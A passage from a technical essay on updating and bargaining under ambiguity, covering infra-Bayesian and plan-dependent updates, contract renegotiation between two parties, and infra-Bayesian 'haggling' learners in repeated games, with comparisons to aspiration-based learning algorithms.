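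If red and black are the only options, the agent can use one updated set after either choice, with the chance of red exactly 1/2. This no longer works if the agent can also choose a sure 0.6 when the ball is not yellow, with the payment on yellow unchanged. The agent still makes the same choices at the start. But to prefer black to the sure 0.6 after learning that the ball is not yellow, it must believe that the chance of red is at most 0.4, and to prefer red it must believe that the chance is at least 0.6.

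The next table compares the methods when yellow pays 1 and the agent chooses between the two original bets.

| Method | Black or yellow, before | Red or yellow, before | Black, after | Red, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each prior separately | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Infra-Bayesian update | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Rectangular set | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Plan-dependent update | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

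Plan-dependent updating keeps the chosen option optimal but can change the ranking of the others. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no update rule can always preserve the ranking of all feasible options if the agent must remain a maxmin agent with the same utility function and with priors that assign probability only to states still possible. The infra-Bayesian update does preserve this ranking. The theorem doesn't apply to it because an agent with offsets is no longer a maxmin agent in this sense.

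Both methods make choices depend on what might have happened, which Epstein and Schneider rule out by assumption. The objection to this dependence has some force for a person betting alone, since nobody else can check what the plan was. A signed contract weakens the objection because it records what each party would have received in the other branch, which is the information used in the update.

### Who wants to renegotiate

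Replacing a contract requires both parties' consent. If the original contract was Pareto optimal and both parties update in the infra-Bayesian way, an announcement may make one party regret the contract, but it cannot make both strictly prefer new terms. If it did, both would also have preferred, at the start, a contract with the new terms for that announcement and the old terms otherwise. Such a contract was available, so the original would not have been Pareto optimal.

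Parties who update each prior separately have no such protection. In an invented example, Ann and Ben divide one unit, and the division can depend on the color of the ball. Both have linear utility and get nothing if they disagree. Ann has the usual prior set for the urn. Ben thinks someone has tampered with the draw and is sure the probabilities of red, black and yellow are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If Ann's shares for red, black and yellow are r, k and y, she values the agreement at r/3 plus 2/3 of the smaller of k and y. The Nash solution gives Ben the unit if the ball is red and gives it to Ann otherwise, which is worth 2/3 to Ann and 1/2 to Ben.

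They then learn that the ball is not yellow. If Ann updates each prior separately, her claim to the unit if the ball is black is worth 0 to her. Ben now gives red a chance of 2/3, so his claim is worth 2/3 to him. Both prefer any fixed division that gives Ben more than 2/3 and Ann more than nothing to the old contract. If they apply the Nash solution again, with the old contract as the disagreement point, they share the surplus of 1/3 equally. Ann gets 1/6 of the unit whatever the color, and Ben gets 5/6.

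Ann would at first have valued a contract that ended this way at 1/6 instead of 2/3. At the start, she would have given up a lot for a clause that banned renegotiation or kept the announcement from her. Ben would have opposed the clause, since the chance to renegotiate raises his expected share from 0.5 to 0.625. He can get this without deceiving Ann, by waiting for the news and making an offer that she then wants to accept.

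Each of the remedies prevents this, with different effects on the contract:

- If Ann uses the infra-Bayesian update, her claim on black is still worth 2/3 to her after the news. Any change that she would accept costs Ben more than he would gain from it.
- If Ann adopts the smallest rectangular set, it contains Ben's distribution. The parties then have nothing to gain from a bet, and the Nash solution is worth 1/2 to each. An even split achieves it and leaves nothing to renegotiate, but the parties have lost the gain from their original contract.
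- If Ann uses plan-dependent updating, the parties first have to settle what she chose from, because she did not choose the contract alone. A reasonable answer is every agreement that would have left Ben at least as well off. She can then keep the priors under which the chance of red is at most 2/3. Her claim is worth 1/3 and Ben's is worth 2/3, so no surplus remains.

Inconsistent updating is harmless when the parties have agreed on a fixed division of a fixed total and their prior sets share a distribution. After any announcement to which the shared distribution gives a positive probability, its updated version belongs to both updated sets. By the result of Billot and colleagues, the parties still cannot both gain from a bet. Inconsistent updating is riskier for contracts whose terms depend on what happens, which are also the contracts that can give cautious parties more than a fixed division.

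The reversal comes from combining separate updating with the maxmin rule, not from the prior set alone. *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium* (Beissner and Zierhut, 2019) studies traders who have prior sets but prefer one option to another only if it is better under every distribution. For these traders, updating every prior by Bayes' rule guarantees dynamic consistency and Pareto efficiency. With such preferences, Ann would turn down Ben's offer, because trading the unit on black for 1/6 in either case would leave her worse off if most of the remaining balls are black.

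Beissner and Zierhut also find that news can create new uncertainty. In the urn example, Ann knew that red had a chance of exactly 1/3, but after updating each prior she knows only that it is between 1/3 and 1. An alternative is to keep only the priors under which the news was most likely. Here that leaves red with a chance of exactly 1/3 and black with 2/3, so Ann would keep her claim. But in the other pair of bets, where yellow pays nothing, this rule makes the agent switch from preferring red to preferring black after the news.

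### Bargaining afresh after the news

Even with consistent parties, the contract has to be binding. Suppose the ball is yellow. Ann is due the whole unit and Ben nothing, so Ben would like to renegotiate from a disagreement point of zero, where the Nash solution would give each of them half. Ann refuses if she can enforce the contract; otherwise, they renegotiate and Ben gets his half.

This result does not depend on ambiguity. Ben agreed to receive nothing on yellow in exchange for the whole unit on red, which he considered more likely than Ann did. The Nash solution of the original problem maximizes the product of the parties' gains, each evaluated over all three colors, so it can give one party everything on one color if the other gains enough on another. If they bargain again after the news, they divide only the gains within one branch.

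Because Ann is cautious, what she expects if the ball is yellow affects how she bargains if it is not. Suppose she and Ben know from the start that they will bargain again after either announcement, so she expects half a unit if the ball is yellow. With the infra-Bayesian update, this expectation determines her offsets when she hears that the ball is not yellow. She still values an agreement at r/3 plus 2/3 of the smaller of k and y, but y is now 1/2. Getting more than half a unit on black therefore adds nothing for her, because her worst case would shift to an urn with no black balls. The Nash solution gives her 1/8 on red and 1/2 on black. If she had still been due the whole unit on yellow, the same calculation would have given her nothing on red and the whole unit on black, as in the contract.

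| | Ann's shares on red, black and yellow | Value to Ann at the start | Value to Ben at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding contract | 0, 1 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Contract renegotiated by an Ann who updates each prior separately | 1/6, 1/6 and 1 | 0.167 | 0.625 |
| No contract, infra-Bayesian Ann | 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.688 |

Fresh bargaining also wastes part of the possible gain. A binding contract that gave Ann nothing on red and 0.6 on black or yellow would be worth 0.4 to her and 0.7 to Ben, so both would prefer it to the last row. But Ben prefers the last row to the contract the Nash solution recommends at the start, so he has a reason to delay signing until after the announcement if he can, although neither party's preferences have changed.

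## Bargaining by infra-Bayesian learners in repeated games

In the bargains discussed so far, the parties could usually list the possible agreements and sign a contract. Two AI agents that meet repeatedly may be unable to sign contracts or talk, and each may know only its own rewards and the other's past actions. An agreement between them is then a pattern of play that both keep up. Infra-Bayesian researchers have proposed a way for learners to find such patterns, but have proved only some of the results they hope for.

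### Learning about an equal

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the other player and gives each a probability. Its predictions become accurate if the list includes the truth, a condition called a grain of truth. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains why this condition is hard to meet when both players learn. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may not itself belong to H, so if both play well, each may face a strategy they had ruled out.

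For example, H might contain only strategies that repeat one action forever. To do well against such an opponent, a player should watch what it does and respond, but that responsive strategy is not in H. Adding such strategies to H calls for a more complex learner, which may again lie outside the expanded H.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem for idealized Bayesian agents that predict their own actions and everyone else's. The agents use reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, so an agent's hypotheses can include worlds containing agents like itself. Such agents converge to an equilibrium in which each plays a best response to its beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the players are. Two copies of an agent can then cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each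 treats its choice as evidence about the other's. But many oracles are possible, and *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a research post based on an idea of Kosoy's, objects that all the agents have to use the same one. Kosoy and Pathak still consider the general problem open.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can avoid the problem because it can be true without being complete. For example, Alice's hypothesis "If I cooperate, Bob will cooperate in the next round" doesn't specify what Bob does after Alice defects, or why.

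### The haggling algorithm

The proposal in *Infra-Bayesian haggling* is for games repeated forever. Each hypothesis is a simple finite-state machine. In each state, it specifies what the other players may do in response to each of the learner's actions, and which state comes next. If they do anything else, the learner knows that the hypothesis is false. A hypothesis's value is the highest average reward, with later rewards discounted, that the learner can guarantee if the hypothesis is true.

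The learner's list is finite and always includes the hypothesis that the others may do anything. No experience can refute this one, and its value is the learner's security level. The learner also has a prior probability for each hypothesis. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Keep the hypotheses that are consistent with everything so far.
2. Among these, find the ones with the highest value.
3. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to their prior probabilities.
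4. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis until the other players do something it rules out, then return to step 1.

The learner assumes the worst within each hypothesis but is optimistic when it chooses among them. Without this optimism, it would not haggle. A maxmin agent that combined all the hypotheses into one prior set would have to allow for any behavior, and would settle for its security level from the start.

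Optimism can hurt a learner if its early mistakes are permanent. Some opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate until the other player defects once and then defect forever. A learner that begins by trying to exploit such an opponent loses any chance of cooperation. The proposal therefore assumes that hypotheses are *resettable*, meaning that the learner can always get back to the starting state. This excludes negotiations in which one outrageous demand ends the talks for good.

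### Passwords

In the post's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. To settle on cooperation, both learners have to start cooperating at about the same time. If Alice hypothesizes that Bob will cooperate from the first round, her hypothesis fails immediately if Bob is still trying something else.

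Password hypotheses give the learners many chances to start cooperating in the same round. Under such a hypothesis, the other player may do anything while the learner plays a particular sequence of actions, the password, and will then cooperate for as long as the learner does. Suppose Alice's password is defect, cooperate, defect, and Bob's is cooperate, defect, defect. If they start in the same round, neither hypothesis rules anything out for three rounds. From the fourth round on, both cooperate, as both hypotheses predicted. If Bob had started one round later, he would have defected in the fourth round, and Alice would have dropped her hypothesis.

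Neither Alice nor Bob recognizes the other's password. The passwords matter only because they make the learners wait different lengths of time before cooperating. Each learner then has a false explanation for why the other cooperates, but nothing in their experience contradicts it.

The post conjectures that learners will find the best outcome this way when a game has only one Pareto-optimal outcome, provided the prior keeps enough weight on password hypotheses and the passwords vary enough in length. The argument is that there are far more passwords than ways for the learners to be out of step. If hypotheses have up to 20 states and a learner picks a password hypothesis at least a tenth of the time, then under this argument there are about 200 × 200 = 40,000 combinations of timing between two learners. There are over a million passwords of length 20, so the learners should coincide before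 running out of passwords. This assumes their timing is roughly random, which nobody has proved.

### Lowering demands in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Each learner starts with its most rewarding hypothesis, under which it can defect while the other cooperates. Both defect, so both hypotheses fail. The learners move on to hypotheses under which they get a payoff of 3 most of the time, then to ones with lower payoffs. The post calls the value of a learner's current hypothesis its demand. The learners can settle only when some pattern of play gives each at least its demand.

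How quickly a demand falls depends mainly on how many ambitious hypotheses the learner has and how long each takes to fail. The prior probabilities affect only the order in which it tries hypotheses of equal value. In a simplified example, both demands start at 3 and fall at steady rates, and the learners settle as soon as their demands are compatible.

| Speed at which Alice's demand falls | Rewards of Alice and Bob | Product of gains over (1, 1) |
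|---|---|---|
| Same as Bob's | (2, 2) | 1 |
| Twice Bob's | (1.5, 2.25) | 0.625 |
| Three times Bob's | (1.2, 2.4) | 0.28 |
| Four times Bob's | (1, 2.5) or (1, 1) | 0 |

In the second row, both players cooperate three-quarters of the time, and in the remaining rounds Bob defects while Alice cooperates. In the last row, Alice's demand has fallen to 1, which she can guarantee by always defecting. She may still find a hypothesis under which she always cooperates and Bob defects half the time, giving her 1 and Bob 2.5. According to the post, (1, 1) is more likely, because the hypothesis that allows anything is simple and cannot be falsified. If Alice adopts it and always defects, Bob's best response is to defect too.

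According to the post, the learners will probably divide their time between the pubs in a game where two friends prefer different pubs but would rather be together than apart. If one friend always goes to the same pub, the other will learn to join them there. A prior that favors simple hypotheses could also lead learners to an obvious choice when several would work. For example, if players win a prize for putting the letters A, B and C in the same order, most people choose ABC.

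### What the proof covers

The post proves a guarantee for a single learner. If the other players' behavior satisfies some hypothesis on the learner's list, a sufficiently patient learner gets at least the value of that hypothesis, minus an arbitrarily small shortfall. The true hypothesis never fails, so the hypothesis the learner is following always has at least as high a value. Either the learner gets about what the hypothesis it is following guarantees, or that hypothesis fails after a limited number of disappointing rounds.

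The shortfall is at most

(1 − γ) × 3|H|N²R,

where γ is the discount factor, |H| is the number of hypotheses, N is the largest number of states in any of them, and R is the range of rewards. With 1,000 hypotheses of up to 10 states and a reward range of 3, this is 900,000 × (1 − γ). To keep it below 0.1, the learner has to look about 9 million rounds ahead. This is only an upper bound, and haggling may be much faster in practice. A further result covers infinite classes of hypotheses by letting the list grow as the learner becomes more patient.

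The proof does not establish that two learners will cooperate. A learner can be sure that the hypothesis allowing anything is true, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma this guarantees a payoff of only 1, the reward for mutual defection. In some games it guarantees less than a maxmin player could get by randomizing. In the earlier version of matching pennies, for example, randomizing secured 1/3, but a learner that follows a fixed policy is guaranteed only −1.

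The conjecture is that two players end up either close to a Pareto-optimal outcome or with one player at its security level and the other responding as well as it can. Even if their demands become compatible, they may have used up many suitable passwords by accident, and their patterns of play still have to line up. The post suggests hypotheses that tolerate small deviations, but does not show that these are enough.

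### Three players

With three or more players, some can settle without the others. According to the post, a group will probably do this once its members can guarantee what they demand whatever the outsiders do, and the outsiders will then have to adapt.

In one example, each of three players names a partner. If two name each other, those two get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise all three get 1/3. Every learner starts by demanding 5/12, and eventually two of them succeed. This outcome is Pareto optimal, but a player equally likely to be any of the three expects only 2/3 × 5/12 = 5/18, so all three would have done better in expectation by agreeing beforehand not to pair up and taking 1/3 each.

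Haggling can also lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone than another available one. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if the requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they each get 2 and Charlie gets nothing, whatever he asks for. Any other requests leave everyone with nothing. If all three start at 3 and lower their demands at similar rates, Alice and Bob settle at 2 and the result is (2, 2, 0), although all three would do better with (3, 3, 1). To reach that outcome, Charlie would have to lower his demands much faster than the others.

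Kosoy, who guided the post's author, calls the resulting review "hardly impartial." Kosoy describes the outcome of haggling as a new equilibrium concept that could be important for understanding several agents at once, but says that there is "not even a rigorous conjecture at present." Kosoy thinks researchers could complete the theory either by making convergence to this equilibrium a goal and designing efficient algorithms that achieve it, or by showing that convergence follows from reasonable requirements on a single learner. Kosoy does not know whether games with more than two players always have a Pareto-efficient equilibrium of this kind.

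### How haggling differs from the Nash solution

The learners do not maximize the product of their gains, which they could not calculate without knowing each other's rewards. The Prisoner's Dilemma is symmetric, so the Nash solution with a disagreement point of (1, 1) is (2, 2). Haggling gives this result only if the learners concede at similar rates. These rates do not affect the Nash solution, which depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point.

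Like the Nash bargaining solution, haggling is invariant to rescaling, provided the learners' lists and priors do not depend on the units. Because the hypotheses have no offsets, their ranking stays the same when Bob's rewards are measured in a different unit or from a different zero.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives can fail. In the table's second row, Alice gets 1.5 and Bob gets 2.25. Suppose a new rule prevents Bob from averaging more than 2.25, so his demand starts at 2.25 and falls at the same speed as before. The old outcome is still possible, but the learners now settle at (2.1, 1.8). Bob gets less because he no longer has more ambitious hypotheses to work through while Alice lowers her demand. Thomson thought a reasonable compromise should allow this kind of response.

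In this simplified version, the demands follow a path from very high rewards down to the frontier, much like the path from the utopia point in Peters and Bossert's work on regret, except that the path here results from the learners' lists of hypotheses rather than from a chosen rule. A designer who wants an agent to bargain well therefore has a reason to give it a long list of ambitious hypotheses. The extra delay does not lower the payoffs of infinitely patient learners, so the theory sets no limit on how stubborn an agent should be. If the agents discount future rewards, two agents designed this way could fail to agree for most of the period that matters to their payoffs.

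### Learners with aspirations

Economists and computer scientists had already studied simpler learners that lower their demands. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) analyzes one called the S-algorithm. The learner has an aspiration level α and repeats its action if its last reward r was at least α. Otherwise, it picks an action at random. It then updates its aspiration to λα + (1 − λ)r, where λ is between 0 and 1.

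Suppose two such learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma with λ = 0.99 and aspirations that start at 3. While both aspirations exceed 2, no outcome satisfies both learners. Their average reward is about 1.4, so their aspirations fall below 2 after roughly 100 rounds. The next time both happen to cooperate, they are satisfied and cooperate from then on. A learner with a higher λ lowers its aspiration more slowly, much like one with more ambitious hypotheses.

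The S-algorithm reaches near-Pareto outcomes against itself only under certain conditions, and some opponents can push its payoff below its security level. Crandall and Goodrich therefore modify it to change its aspiration occasionally. They prove that the modified version guarantees nearly as high a payoff as any single action can, and find that it is efficient against itself in most games.

*Average Testing and the Efficient Boundary* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2011) proves something close to the two-player conjecture for another simple learner. This learner keeps its current strategy if its reward exceeds its average so far by a small margin, and otherwise picks a strategy at random. Each strategy is a fixed sequence of actions for a block of rounds. If the blocks are long enough, the average rewards of two such learners almost certainly converge to outcomes that are nearly Pareto optimal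 and nearly as good for each player as the best reward it can guarantee with a single action. The theorem covers almost all two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma above.

The blocks are necessary. In one of their examples, the four combinations of actions give rewards of (2, 0), (0, 2), (3, 1) and (1, 3). Learners that choose one action at a time can cycle through all four and average 1.5 each, although alternating between the last two would give them 2 each. With longer blocks, they can try this alternation as a single strategy. Password hypotheses can end in a repeating cycle for the same reason.

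*Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* also has a counterpart to the exception in the haggling conjecture, where one player ends up at its security level. It finds that the steady states of another aspiration model are either Pareto efficient or a special kind of equilibrium of the one-round game.

In another paper, Crandall and Goodrich describe an earlier aspiration algorithm as taking a "Nash bargaining perspective" instead of a Nash equilibrium one. The rule above involves compromise, but it does not multiply the players' gains or compare them.

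These learners need even less information than infra-Bayesian ones, since they see only their own rewards. Two players can therefore reach near-efficient outcomes without infra-Bayesian methods. The advantage of infra-Bayesian methods is a guarantee that also applies to other kinds of opponents. If Bob's behavior satisfies a complicated hypothesis on Alice's list, she will eventually do at least as well as if she had known this from the start.

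### Results for single robust learners

Recent work on robust learning has made this kind of guarantee more precise by bounding a learner's regret, the gap between its actual reward and what it could have guaranteed by knowing the true hypothesis from the start. Appel and Kosoy study learning in repeated episodes with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. They show that total regret over T episodes can be kept to at most H√(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so over a million episodes its T-dependent factor is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the new bound.

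Unlike the haggling proof, these results allow random outcomes, so a single surprising observation need not refute a hypothesis. But Appel and Kosoy do not provide an algorithm that runs in reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak provide one for a narrower problem, in which the learner chooses a point in a ball, outcomes are also points in a ball, and rewards are linear. Each hypothesis puts linear constraints on the average outcome. Their algorithm picks the option with the best worst case under its current estimate, with a penalty for outcomes that are implausible under that estimate. It repeats this option until the average outcome strays too far from the estimate, then revises the estimate and chooses again. Its regret grows at about √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

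Small changes make the problem much harder. If the outcomes form a simplex, such as the set of probability distributions over a finite list, finding the best option is NP-hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best option is easy but learning is hard.

If the learner has only a few options, an older algorithm called Exp3 keeps regret low without much computation. This would be enough to choose between the two actions in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but bargaining also involves strategies that span many rounds. Exp3's regret grows with the square root of the number of options, so a learner that treated a million passwords as separate options could have about 700 times the regret of a learner with two options.

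Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent on a choice between two options that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, respectively. In risky worlds, the better option also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The agent treated whether the world was risky as ambiguous. They compared it with Bayesian agents that gave risky worlds a probability of 99% or 1%.

| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
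|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the losses caused by a badly wrong prior, but gave up a lot of reward when the world was almost always safe. The agent with the correct prior did just as well in risky worlds, so the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage depends on not knowing the odds.

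Unlike this cautious agent, a haggling learner is optimistic. It would start with the hypothesis that the world is safe, because the reward would be higher if that were true, and would risk losing 1,000 to test it. Resettability does not rule this out, because the learner can carry on as before after the loss. In the haggling guarantee, the loss only widens the range of rewards, R, so a sufficiently patient learner can absorb it. An agent that took the cautious approach in the Prisoner's Dilemma might never try for more than its security level.

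Low regret for each learner also does not guarantee a good outcome for both. Two learners can end up defecting forever without violating their regret bounds, as long as neither one's behavior satisfies a hypothesis that guarantees the other more than 1. Deriving the haggling result from requirements on single learners, as Kosoy hopes to do, would require a further condition that rules this out.

Aryal and colleagues' experiments involve one learner, a small set of hypotheses and no changing states, so they do not test bargaining either. No published experiment seems to have two infra-Bayesian learners play each other. Such a test would also have to address what happens when learners keep experimenting after they settle, since one player's experiment can refute the hypothesis that keeps the other cooperating. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* suggests that the learners might use longer passwords to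 return to an agreement, but leaves this open.
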